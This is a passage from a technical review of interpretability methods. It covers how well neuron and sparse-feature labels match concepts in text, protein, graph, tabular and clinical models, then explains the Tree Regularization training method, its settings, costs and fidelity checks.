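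That rule had to be given the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A version without this information still reached 90.2% on 500 other features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. But the language models probably did not rely on the number of marks. When Chen removed the difference between the two kinds of passage, the result of the one original scorer still available changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

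Chen also rechecked OpenAI's scores for 400 units. GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the actual activations. Predicting a passage's true average activation for every token in it would score 0.288, because the test mixes passages that strongly activate the unit with random ones, and telling the two apart earns much of the score. A moderate score therefore does not prove that a description identifies the right words.

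The descriptions do carry some information, however. In a fairer test with 49 features of GPT-2 small and ordinary passages of text, a commercial model called Jev predicted each feature's activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given the description of a different feature.

### Proteins and DNA

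Proteins meet all three requirements. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists have labelled many proteins position by position. The Swiss-Prot database, for instance, records which positions bind a metal ion and which belong to a certain domain, a section of the chain with its own structure and often its own function. A protein language model, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids, has an activation for every unit at every position.

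Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, compared 433 Swiss-Prot concepts with the units and sparse features of ESM-2, in a version with six layers of 320 units. They tried five activation thresholds for each pair of feature and concept and kept the best. Their score, F1, combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When a feature is treated as a detector of a concept, precision is the share of active positions that have the label, and recall would normally be the share of labelled positions where the feature is active. But this recall penalises features that are more specific than the labels. One feature was active at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain, and nowhere else. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011. With a precision of 1, its IoU would also be 0.011, and Network Dissection would reject it.

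Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as detected if the feature is active anywhere in it. By this count, the feature detected all 45 domains in the test data, which raised its recall and F1 to 1. But the score no longer penalises labels that are too broad. If the labelled domains were ten times as long, the feature would still score 1. From the label "tyrosine recombinase" we know where to look for the feature, but not what it responds to at those two positions.

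A match required an F1 above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

| Per layer, at most | Units | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Number available | 320 | 10,240 |
| Number that match a concept | 46 | 2,548 |
| Distinct concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

There are 32 times as many sparse features as units, which explains part of the difference. The share that match a concept rises from 14% of units to 25% of sparse features. The increase in distinct concepts is the stronger evidence that most concepts are spread over several units.

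Simon and Zou also shuffled the weights of ESM-2. None of the resulting features matched a biological concept such as a binding site, although hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid. Heap and colleagues likewise found that features in language models with random weights tended to respond to single tokens. Unlike the description scores for text, the protein labels separate simple features from biological ones.

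Swiss-Prot is incomplete, so some proteins lack labels for patterns they contain. In one case, a feature for a pattern called the Nudix box was active on a protein without that label. Another database, InterPro, lists the pattern for this protein, so the feature was correctly active and the Swiss-Prot label was missing.

Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the sparse features match any Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 features and then predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation with the actual values was 0.72. This is much higher than the scores for text, but the task was easier because Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, not at each position, and had access to the database's information about the protein.

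They also changed features to see how the predictions changed. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features follow this pattern. Raising one of these features at a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Raising a feature that responds to any glycine affected only the position where it was raised.

Position labels are also useful for other components. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that one attention head in the protein model TAPE directs 64% of its attention to sites where cells chemically modify the finished protein, though these make up only 0.8% of positions. The review cautions that the model may not use the sites for its predictions. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained sparse autoencoders on protein models,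 partly in the hope of discovering new biology.

DNA should suit the method for the same reasons. Its letters can be identified individually, and databases mark where genes begin and end. According to the same review, what DNA language models learn is still an open question.

### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the connections between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the connections are chemical bonds. A graph neural network updates each node using information from its neighbours, so each unit has one activation per node.

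Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) needed no human annotators for *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, because a computer can derive the labels from the graph. Their basic concepts include "is a carbon atom", "is next to an oxygen atom" and "has more than five neighbours". They use beam search to combine these into compositional labels, as Mu and Andreas do.

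Their score multiplies the IoU by the share of the unit's total activation that falls on nodes with the concept. Suppose a unit has activations of 4, 4 and 2 on three nodes, and the concept applies to the first two and to one other node. The unit and the concept share two of the four nodes involved, so the IoU is 0.5. The two shared nodes account for 8 of the total activation of 10, so the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A weak response outside the concept therefore lowers the score less than a strong one.

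In a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, the researchers found units for carbon rings and for NO₂ groups, both of which chemists associate with mutations. At least three units detected NO₂, with slightly different labels. In a network that classifies film genres from graphs of actors who worked together, many units had a perfect score of 1. One unit was active for nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted towards "action". Another was active for nodes with at most five neighbours and counted towards "romance".

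These labels are exact, but they describe only what the basic concepts can express. The researchers chose a different set of concepts for each task. As in image networks, a high score doesn't mean a unit is important. In the networks for molecules and for online discussions, the most important units typically scored around 0.5.

Two results differ from those for images. In graph networks with ten layers, the average score fell from layer to layer. Longer training also lowered the scores. The networks for molecules were equally accurate after 100 and 400 passes through the training data, but their units were much easier to label after 100. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest considering this when deciding how long to train.

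### Tables

In a table of patients, each row is an input and each column a measurement. A patient's temperature is a single number that is always in the same column, whereas a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph and cover many pixels. A typical network for tables also mixes all the columns in its first layer, so each unit has one activation per row, not one per cell.

A concept can then only be a rule about the whole row, and the IoU has to count patients. Consider a unit and eight patients:

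| Patient | Temperature (°C) | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Unit active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9 | 118 | 95 | yes |
| 2 | 38.4 | 109 | 120 | yes |
| 3 | 39.1 | 104 | 110 | yes |
| 4 | 38.6 | 88 | 125 | no |
| 5 | 37.0 | 112 | 130 | no |
| 6 | 36.8 | 72 | 118 | no |
| 7 | 37.1 | 121 | 84 | yes |
| 8 | 36.9 | 80 | 122 | no |

The rule "temperature above 38" is true for patients 1 to 4. Three of them activate the unit, and five patients match the rule, activate the unit or both, so the IoU is 3/5, or 0.6. "Heart rate above 100" scores 4/5, or 0.8. A longer rule, "temperature above 38 and heart rate above 100, or blood pressure below 90", is true for exactly the four patients who activate the unit, so its IoU is 1. A doctor might read this rule as a sign of serious infection or shock.

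But "heart rate above 100 and blood pressure below 126" also has an IoU of 1, and it has no such meaning. For a new patient with a temperature of 37.0, a heart rate of 110 and a blood pressure of 100, the first rule predicts that the unit is inactive, and the second that it is active.

More patients would rule out many such accidental matches, but the search would still choose thresholds in the table to fit the unit. In Broden, people decided what counts as a lamp before anyone looked at the units. A high IoU in a table is therefore weaker evidence that the unit represents something a doctor would recognise. Fixing the thresholds in advance, for example at standard clinical limits, would bring the procedure closer to Network Dissection.

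The rules also have the same form as a decision tree, so labelling a unit in a network for tables amounts to building a small tree for that unit. A tree for the network's final prediction may be more useful.

### Recordings from patients

Clinical recordings, such as intensive-care records, have many variables like a table, but they also extend over time. One can therefore mark a region in them, as in a picture, such as "blood pressure between hours 10 and 14". Hardly anyone has labelled such regions with clinical concepts. Recent studies either learn the concepts and name them afterwards, or compute labels by formula.

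Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, took the first approach. They studied networks that predict outcomes such as death from the first 48 hours of data on up to 135 variables. Their sparse autoencoder describes each concept by a small set of variables and up to four time windows. A window has a centre μ and a width σ, and its weight at time t is

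g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

For a window centred on hour 20 with a width of 3 hours, the weight is 1 at hour 20, 0.61 at hour 23 and 0.14 at hour 26. A language model then reads the measurements of the patients in whom each concept is most active and names the concept.

Four clinicians rated the plausibility of the concepts, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 on a Likert scale. These ratings do not show that the concepts are accurate. The training also includes a penalty that pushes each concept towards variables from one body system, such as the heart or the kidneys, which partly explains why the concepts look plausible to doctors. Removing the measurements that the method marks as important gives better evidence of accuracy. For four of the five networks tested, this changed the predictions more than removing the measurements chosen by any competing method.

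Formulas are easier to apply to electrical recordings of the brain (EEG), for which researchers have long used standard measures. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) compares three networks with 63 such measures, including the strength of different frequencies and the relations between channels. Each formula gives a value for any stretch of recording, so no one has to label the recordings, but as with graphs, only concepts with a formula can become labels.

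A common way to check such a label is to remove the concept from the input and see whether the activation changes. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) show how this can mislead in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*. They removed the alpha band, brain activity at 8–12 cycles per second, from EEG recordings. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 cycles per second. Across 27 combinations of network, dataset and layer, removing alpha changed the sparse features 7.33 times as much on average as removing the control band, which seems to show that the features represent alpha.

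However, alpha is stronger than the control band, so removing it changes the recording 3 to 8 times as much. Cao and colleagues repeated the test but removed only part of the alpha band, so that both edits changed the recording equally. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations alpha no longer had the larger effect. The features that had responded most to alpha had an average correlation of −0.07 with the strength of alpha in unedited recordings, so they were not simple alpha detectors.

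This problem also applies to photographs. When LINE removes a volcano from a picture, it changes a large area, so a fair control would change an equally large area of something else.

For electrical recordings of the heart (ECG), *CADENCE* (2026) also uses sparse features, because testing a network for known concepts requires a label for each one and can't discover unnamed concepts. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) adds two checks that apply to any such method. The first tests whether a single feature matches a clinical concept, since a layer's information about the concept may be spread over many features. The second tests whether the same features reappear after retraining the sparse autoencoder from a different random start. If they don't, the labels describe one training run of the autoencoder rather than the network.

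### Which requirement fails

Labels are the most common obstacle. Only tables also lack suitable parts, and a better annotator would not solve that problem.

| Data | Parts | Labels on the parts | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Moments in a clip | Fail: detectors cover too few sounds | Not used: AND takes one value per clip |
| Text in a language model | Tokens | Fail for meaning, so a language model predicts them | Yes |
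| Text in the sentence-pair network | Words | Only grammar and the words themselves | Fail: one value per pair |
| Proteins | Amino acids | Yes, with gaps | Yes |
| Graphs | Nodes | Yes, for concepts that a rule can define | Yes |
| Tables | Fail: cells don't form regions | Rules about the whole row | Fail: one value per row |
| Patient recordings | Times and variables | Fail, except for concepts with a formula | Depends on the network |

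## How to train a network to resemble a small decision tree

Decision trees suit tabular data better than unit labels do, but a tree that imitates an ordinary network may need a great many questions. Tree Regularization therefore adds a penalty during training that favours networks a small tree can imitate.

### The training objective

Training searches for weights W that make a number called the objective as small as possible. Wu and colleagues use

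objective(W) = Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Ω(W)

yₙ is the correct answer for example n, either 0 or 1, and ŷₙ is the network's predicted probability that the answer is 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Ω(W) is the average path length of a tree that imitates the network, and the user sets the penalty strength λ.

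Suppose one network has a total loss of 100 and an average path length of 8, while another has a loss of 110 and a path length of 3. With λ = 1, the objectives are 108 and 113, so the first network is better. With λ = 5, they are 140 and 125, so the second is better.

Penalties of this form are common in machine learning and are called regularization. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. For the weights 3, −1 and 0, L1 is 4 and L2 is 10. Tree Regularization penalizes the path length instead.

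### Computing the penalty

For a given set of weights, the computation has four steps:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and round each predicted probability to "yes" or "no".
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts these answers from the inputs.
3. Prune the tree by removing questions that don't help it predict the network's answers on other inputs.
4. Count the questions on each input's path and take the average.

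The tree learns from the network's answers, not from the correct ones, so it should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

Wu and colleagues fit the tree with scikit-learn, a Python library. The program starts with all the inputs in one group and searches for the question that best separates "yes" answers from "no" answers. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers in the group. Ten inputs with five "yes" answers have an impurity of 0.5. A question that splits them into two groups of five, one with four "yes" answers and the other with one, lowers the impurity to 0.32. A question that separates them perfectly lowers it to 0, so the program would choose that one. It then repeats the search within each new group.

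If 60% of the inputs reach a prediction after one question, 30% after two and 10% after three, the average path length is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5.

When the data are sequences, such as hourly measurements from a patient, each time step counts as a separate input. The tree uses only the measurements from that step, although the network can also use earlier ones. If a network predicts several outcomes, each outcome has its own tree, and the penalty is the sum of the trees' average path lengths.

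### Path length or number of questions

Wu and colleagues penalise path length instead of the total number of questions because it reflects the work per prediction.

A tree with more questions can have a shorter average path. Suppose tree A settles 99% of inputs with one question and sends the other 1% through four more levels, which contain 15 questions. It has 16 questions, but its average path length is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04. Tree B has three questions, but every input needs two of them, so each prediction takes about twice as much work as the average prediction from tree A.

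In a longer paper from 2021, Wu and colleagues tried both penalties on four public datasets, and the penalty on the number of questions did worse than the one on path length. As they raised its strength, the networks tended to jump from complex and accurate to simple and inaccurate, with few in between. They suggest that limiting the number of questions allows few useful trees. The number of questions also varies more than the path length, which makes it harder to estimate during training.

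Path length has a drawback for someone who wants to check the whole tree. The 15 rare questions in tree A add almost nothing to the penalty, but a doctor would have to read all of them to learn how the tree treats unusual patients.

### Why the penalty has no gradient

Networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training procedure computes how fast the objective would change if that weight changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The procedure then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.

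Gradient descent doesn't work with the path length. Suppose a tiny change in one weight lowers the network's probability for a patient from 0.53 to 0.52. Both round to "yes". If no other patient's answer changes either, the tree and its path length stay the same, so the slope is zero. If the change instead moves a patient from 0.501 to 0.499, the answer flips. The program may then choose different questions, and the path length can jump. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

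Wu and colleagues also tried methods that don't need an exact gradient, such as Nelder–Mead, which searches by comparing the objective at several points. These methods either ran far too slowly or got stuck in poor solutions that depended on the starting point.

### The path-length estimator

Tree Regularization solves this with a second network, the path-length estimator, which predicts the average path length from the main network's weights. It takes all of these weights as input, not a patient's data. It has one layer of 25 units and a single output, the estimated path length Ω̂(W). This estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a slope with respect to each of them. During training, Ω̂(W) replaces Ω(W) in the objective.

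The estimator learns from pairs, each consisting of one setting of the main network's weights, Wⱼ, and the true path length for that setting. Its training minimises

Σ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

The first part is the squared error, summed over the settings. If the true path lengths for two settings are 8 and 5, and the estimates are 7 and 5.5, the sum is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The second part is an L2 penalty on the estimator's own weights ξ, with a small strength ε.

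A full training run goes as follows:

1. Train several copies of the main network without the penalty, each from a different random start, and save their weights. Also generate some weights at random. Fit a tree for each setting to find its true path length.
2. Train the estimator on these pairs.
3. Train the main network with the estimated path length in the objective. After each step, save the new weights and fit a tree to find the true path length.
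4. At regular intervals, retrain the estimator on the pairs from recent epochs and on new random weights. An epoch is one pass through the training data.
5. At the end, fit a tree to the finished network. This tree is the explanation.

The first step needs extra pairs because each training step of the main network supplies only one new pair, so there would otherwise be very few at the start. The window of recent epochs excludes old pairs because, as training moves the weights away from their starting values, those pairs describe networks that no longer resemble the current one.

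Wu and colleagues typically use 50 pairs for small artificial datasets and 100 for real ones, which is very little data for such an estimator. The network in their two-dimensional demonstration has 11,210 weights, not counting biases. Connecting all of them to the estimator's 25 units takes about 280,000 weights, so the estimator has 25 times as many weights as the main network, despite having far fewer units. It can hardly learn from 50 pairs how path length depends on weights in general, but it only needs to be accurate near the current weights. This is why it needs recent pairs and regular retraining.

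The table shows the schedules from the 2017 paper. The signal-and-noise data are artificial sequences. The real data come from patients with sepsis, patients with HIV and recordings of speech.

| Data | Epochs for the main network | Retraining interval, in epochs | Epochs per retraining | Minimum leaf size | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 250 | 100 | 500 | none | no |
| Signal and noise | 300 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | yes |
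| Sepsis, HIV | 300 | 25 | 5,000 | 1,000 | yes |
| Speech | 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 5,000 | yes |

The 2021 paper gives the retraining interval for the real data as 25 "steps" instead of 25 epochs. For sepsis, with 7,070 training patients in batches of 256, an epoch has 28 steps, so 25 steps would mean retraining about once per epoch. Anyone repeating the experiments has to choose between steps and epochs.

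Unlike L1 and L2 penalties, which are exact, the estimated path length can be wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore lacks those penalties' theoretical guarantees. If the main network's weights change suddenly, the estimator may give inaccurate gradients until it is next retrained.

### Choosing the settings

The user has to choose the penalty strength, the minimum leaf size (the fewest training inputs allowed at an endpoint of the tree), the size of the estimator, and whether to prune the tree. The table lists the signs of a bad choice.

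| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength | The tree is large and differs from run to run | Every input gets the same prediction |
| Minimum leaf size | The tree is long, with endpoints for only a few inputs | The tree is short but often disagrees with the network |
| Pruning | The tree has questions that don't affect the prediction | The tree is short but often disagrees with the network |
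| Estimator size | The estimate never follows the true path length | The estimate is good after retraining but soon drifts away |

The effect of the penalty strength can be very uneven. In the signal-and-noise task, each time step has 14 yes-or-no features, and the correct answer depends on one of them and on a hidden state. Wu and colleagues trained a 20-unit recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next.

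| Penalty strength λ | AUC | Reported average path length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.934 | 37.1 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 28.2 |
| 200 | 0.948 | 26.8 |
| 7,000 | 0.944 | 22.5 |
| 9,000 | 0.906 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.828 | 3.4 |

The path length falls by only a fifth as the penalty strength rises from 10 to 7,000. It then falls by 85% between 7,000 and 10,000, and the AUC drops as well. A user who tried only strengths up to 200 might conclude that the penalty hardly works.

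The path lengths in this table may measure the size of the tree, because the larger ones are too high to be average numbers of questions. With 14 yes-or-no features, no path needs more than 14 questions, since asking about the same feature twice adds no information. The paper's appendix also calls the measure "node count".

The published strengths are not a reliable guide for other implementations either. The task has 5,000 time steps, so a network that always predicts a probability of 0.5 has a total loss of about 3,500 and a path length of 0. At λ = 9,000, the penalty alone for the network in the table is about 82,000. The constant network would be far better by the formula, but training didn't produce it. Either the code scales the two terms differently or training ended far from the minimum. It is safer to try strengths across several powers of ten, then test more values in the range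 where the path length changes.

If the minimum leaf size is too small, the tree can fit a few odd predictions, and the path length becomes hard to estimate because it changes whenever one of them flips. If the minimum is too large, the penalty misses some of the network's complexity. The sepsis data have about 100,000 hourly records for training, so with a minimum of 1,000, each leaf must cover at least about 1% of them. A network could apply complicated rules to a smaller group of patients without lengthening the tree, and the user would notice only by checking fidelity.

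Pruning matters because many trees give the same predictions but have different path lengths. The tree for the three-pixel network has an average path length of 1.75. If it also tested the left pixel whenever the middle pixel is dark, and predicted "no" either way, its predictions would stay the same. But four of the eight images would need an extra test, and the average would rise to 2.25. If the tree-fitting program adds such tests for some weights and not for others, the estimator has to learn differences in path length that are unrelated to the network.

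To prune a tree, the program works from the endpoints back to the first question and tries removing each part. The 2017 version removes a part only if doing so lowers the squared error on separate validation data. This rule would keep the useless question about the left pixel, since removing it leaves the error unchanged. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, instead remove every part that doesn't affect performance. The validation data should contain the network's answers, because pruning against the correct answers could remove questions the tree needs to reproduce the network's mistakes.

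The tree-fitting program may also make random choices, such as which features to consider for a question. The same network can then get a different path length each time the program runs, unless the user fixes the random seed, the number that determines those choices.

Wu and colleagues compared estimators with 25 and 100 units. The larger one predicted the path length extremely well for a few iterations, then quickly got worse, which is typical of overfitting. In the 2021 paper, they add that a more complex estimator would make the method less interpretable. This reason is weak, because users don't have to read the estimator, only the final tree, which is built from the main network's answers.

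The main network's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affects the estimator. If the steps are too large, even recent pairs soon become useless. When Wu and colleagues used a separate tree and estimator for each of several regions of the data, the path length swung between high and low values. The estimators had in effect memorised the previous epoch's path lengths.

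An estimator can fail without producing an error message. In one artificial task with 25 regions, the estimators had too few training pairs, and the network ended up much like one trained without a penalty. To catch this, users can plot the estimated and true path lengths throughout training and compare the final network with one trained at λ = 0. If the curves separate, the estimator needs more pairs or more frequent retraining.

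In their paper on regions, Wu and colleagues report that even a single estimator was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions, although the 2017 paper calls the training procedure "robust and efficient". They developed several fixes, and anyone using the original version will probably need some of them.

### The parabola task

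Wu and colleagues demonstrate the method on points whose x and y coordinates lie between 0 and 1. A point is positive if it lies above the parabola y = 5(x − 0.5)² + 0.4. To encourage overfitting, they flipped the labels of 10% of the points in a band around the curve. The main text reports 500 points, with 30% held out for testing, but the appendix reports 200. The learning rate (0.001 or 0.01) and batch size (100 or 32) also differ between the two. The 2021 paper repeats the values from the main text.

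The network is far larger than the task requires, so that it can also fit the flipped labels. Wu and colleagues trained it with the L1, L2 and tree penalties at many strengths, then fitted a tree to each resulting network and measured the tree's path length.

With strong L1 and L2 penalties, the boundary between positive and negative predictions became a straight line, and accuracy was poor. With a strong tree penalty, the boundary became a staircase of horizontal and vertical pieces that still roughly followed the parabola. At average path lengths below 5, networks with the tree penalty had a higher AUC than those with L1 or L2.

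The staircase appears because each question compares x or y with a threshold and can therefore only divide the square along a vertical or horizontal line. Such a boundary is called axis-aligned.

A few such lines are enough, as a simple example shows. Suppose a tree first checks whether y is above 0.55, then whether x is above 0.25, and finally whether x is below 0.75. It predicts "positive" only inside the rectangle where all three conditions hold. This tree agrees with the true parabola on 92% of the square, with an average path length of 1.79. The best horizontal line agrees on only 78%, and always predicting "negative" agrees on 72%.

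The penalties favour different shapes because they measure different kinds of simplicity. A diagonal line needs only one unit with two weights, so its L1 and L2 penalties can be very small. A tree needs many small steps to approximate that line, so its path length is high. A tree can represent a rectangle easily, but a network needs several units to produce one. The tree penalty therefore helps most when the true rule depends on thresholds of single features, as many clinical rules do. If the rule depends on the difference between two measurements, the tree penalty can push the network away from that rule.

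### Running costs

Wu and colleagues measured the time per epoch on an Intel Core i5 processor. On the speech data, a recurrent network with 10 units took 2,116 seconds with an L2 penalty and 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty, including retraining the estimator. Retraining once every 25 epochs lowers the average to (24 × 2,116 + 3,977)/25, or about 2,190 seconds, which is 3.5% more than with L2.

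This average assumes that the other 24 epochs take no longer than ordinary ones. But finding the true path length after each training step requires fitting a tree, so the real average is probably somewhat higher. The time needed to fit a tree grows linearly with the number of features and slightly faster than linearly with the number of inputs.

The paper's statement that the method takes less than twice as long as L2 is true for speech but not for every dataset. On the sepsis data, an epoch took 2,015 seconds with the tree penalty and retraining, about 2.5 times the 822 seconds for the network alone. Retraining every 25 epochs would bring the average down to 870 seconds per epoch.

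Training time depends heavily on how often the estimator is retrained. In later measurements of a different network on intensive-care data, Wu and colleagues report 2.4 seconds per epoch with L2 regularization, 5.9 seconds to prepare 1,000 pairs, and 21.4 seconds to train a single estimator on them. One retraining therefore took about as long as 11 ordinary epochs. Retraining every 25 epochs would add about 46% to the training time, while retraining after every epoch would make it about 12 times as long.

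Searching for a good penalty strength multiplies the training time, because each strength needs its own training run. At 2,191 seconds per epoch, the 200 epochs for the speech data take about five days. Wu and colleagues list results for 13 strengths on these data, and running all 13 one after another on the same processor would take about 66 days. L1 and L2 penalties need a similar search, but the tree penalty may require more trials because its useful range can be narrow and hard to guess.

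## Checking whether the tree is accurate, faithful and readable

A short tree is useful only if the network is still accurate, the tree agrees with the network, and a person can follow the tree. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement on four tasks and asked clinicians to comment on some of the trees.

### Results on four tasks

In all four tasks, a recurrent network makes a prediction at every step of a sequence. The last column gives the reported advantage of the tree penalty over L1 and L2 penalties on the same network.

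| Task | Data | Prediction | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and noise | 100 artificial sequences, 14 features per step | Whether a hidden rule holds | AUC near 0.9 at a path length of 10, where L1 and L2 need over 25 |
| Sepsis | 11,786 intensive-care patients, 35 features per hour | Five outcomes, including death and mechanical ventilation | AUC higher by 0.05–0.1 at path lengths of 2–10 |
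| HIV | 53,236 patients, 40 features every 4–6 months | 15 outcomes, including low counts of CD4 immune cells | For low CD4 counts, AUC higher by 0.03–0.15 at path lengths of 10–15 |
| Speech | 630 speakers, 26 features per step | Whether the sound is a stop, such as "b" or "g" | AUC higher by 0.05–0.1 at path lengths of 20–30 |

Decision trees grown directly from the data usually did worse than the penalised networks at short path lengths. In predicting which HIV patients have trouble taking their drugs regularly, tree regularization's advantage over L1 and L2 was only 0.03–0.05, and every method did poorly when the path was short.

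Some details of the sepsis test are uncertain. In their 2019 paper, Wu and colleagues put the gains at path lengths of 20–30 instead of 2–10. Both papers list 294 test patients, but subtracting the other two groups from the total leaves 2,947, so the printed number is probably missing a digit. If there were only 294, an AUC gain of 0.05 could easily be chance.

### Small networks without the penalty

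The appendix to the 2017 paper lists results for networks of many sizes, and some of these results weaken the case for the penalty. The table shows part of the sepsis results. Each path length is summed over five trees, one for each outcome. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure.

| Model | Summed path length | AUC, ventilation | AUC, median vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 32.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
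| 5 units, no penalty | 45.4 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 100 units, no penalty | 94.2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 100 units, strength 70 | 61.0 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 100 units, strength 2,000 | 48.2 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 100 units, strength 5,000 | 26.1 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

At a moderate strength of 70, the penalty works as intended, shortening the summed path of the 100-unit network by a third without lowering the AUC. But a network with only five units and no penalty has a shorter path than the 100-unit network at strength 2,000, and a higher AUC for all five outcomes. At strength 5,000, the 100-unit network does worse on every outcome than logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. Logistic regression has a somewhat longer path, but a reader could inspect its 36 numbers per outcome instead of a tree.

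Wu and colleagues base their claim on separate curves for each outcome, which compare the tree penalty with L1 and L2 on a network of 100 units. The tree penalty does better when the path is short. The appendix table doesn't contradict this, because it includes no networks with L1 or L2 penalties. A total path length of 48.2 averages 9.6 per outcome, but the path for one outcome could be much shorter. However, someone who wants a short tree can also choose a smaller network, and the curves only cover one with 100 units.

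The speech results are more favourable. Without a penalty, even a network with a single unit has a path length of 42.6 and an AUC of 0.917. The 75-unit network has a slightly lower AUC at a similar path length, but with a penalty strength of 500 it reaches a path length of 28.4 and an AUC of 0.900. None of the small networks has a path that short. Logistic regression has a path length of 23.5, but its AUC is only 0.775.

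The penalty also compares well on the HIV data. At strength 300, the 100-unit network has a shorter summed path than an unpenalised five-unit network (54.1 against 58.3) and a higher AUC for three of the four outcomes listed, including mortality (0.82 against 0.68). The 100-unit network's summed path is 67.2 without a penalty and 91.0 at strength 0.01, but such a weak penalty should have almost no effect, so the difference may come from chance in training. The tables give one value per setting and no measure of this variation, so small differences between rows mean little.

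### What 90% fidelity allows

The AUCs above measure the performance of the networks, not of the trees a doctor would read. The table gives each tree's fidelity, meaning its agreement with the network on test data.

| Task | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Signal and noise | 0.88 |
| Sepsis | 0.81 (death in hospital), 0.88 (death within 90 days), 0.90 (ventilation), 0.92 and 0.93 (vasopressors) |
| HIV | 0.84 (low CD4 count), 0.88 (treatment success), 0.90 (poor adherence), 0.93 (mortality), 0.93 (onset of AIDS) |
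| Speech | 0.85 |

At a fidelity of 0.90, the tree's prediction differs from the network's in one case out of ten, and these cases need not be random. Suppose a network predicts death for 100 of 1,000 patients. A tree with no splits that predicts survival for everyone would have a fidelity of 0.90 but miss every death the network predicted.

On the artificial task, a tree can score high fidelity by always giving the same answer. In one published example, the network answers "yes" at 587 of 5,000 steps, so a tree that always answers "no" would agree with it 88% of the time. That matches the fidelity reported for another network on this task. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the networks in the fidelity table answer "yes", so we can't tell how much better their trees are than a constant answer.

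The paper also gives no fidelity for networks trained without the penalty, so its table doesn't show that the penalty increased agreement. Craven and Shavlik's trees from 1996 reached 86–96% fidelity without such a penalty, though on smaller networks and different tasks.

A single fidelity figure for the whole tree also hides differences between patients. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes fidelity separately for each endpoint of a tree. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients reach an endpoint with 96% agreement, 150 reach one with 68%, and 50 reach one with 60%. The overall fidelity is 90%, but a doctor treating one of the last 50 patients should put little trust in the explanation. Printing the fidelity at each endpoint would show this.

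Fidelity also doesn't measure how often the tree itself is right. Suppose the network is right for 85% of patients and the tree agrees with it for 90%. The tree could be right for as few as 75% of patients, if every disagreement is on a patient the network got right, or as many as 95%, if every disagreement corrects one of the network's mistakes. Anyone who intends to act on the tree's answers should therefore measure its accuracy directly.

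*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that the gap can be large for linear models that imitate neural networks. On medical insurance costs, a linear imitation matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, where R² is the share of variation that a model accounts for and 1 is perfect. But its R² for the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data, so the imitation had missed what made the network more accurate.

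Fidelity can also differ between groups. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linear imitation had a fidelity of about 0.65 for these homes but 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. Fidelity was also about 0.65 for the highest-income tenth, but the imitation predicted prices better than the network in that group and worse in the middle range. Neither experiment involved decision trees or networks trained to be easy to imitate, so we can't assume the same numbers for tree regularization. The same checks would still make sense for a hospital that wants to use a tree for a new group of patients.

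Wu and colleagues argue that perfect fidelity would be undesirable, because the network should be free to depart from the tree on difficult cases. This is a good argument as far as accuracy is concerned, but it is a drawback for the explanation, since difficult cases are often the ones a doctor most wants explained. They also acknowledge that a tree simple enough for people to follow may be unable to reach a fidelity of 0.95.

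### What the tree leaves out about the past

Unlike the network, the trees appear to use only the current time step. The trees printed in the 2021 paper for the artificial task test only the 14 features of a single step. Trees built this way for patients can use the past only through features that summarise it, such as the number of earlier HIV treatments.

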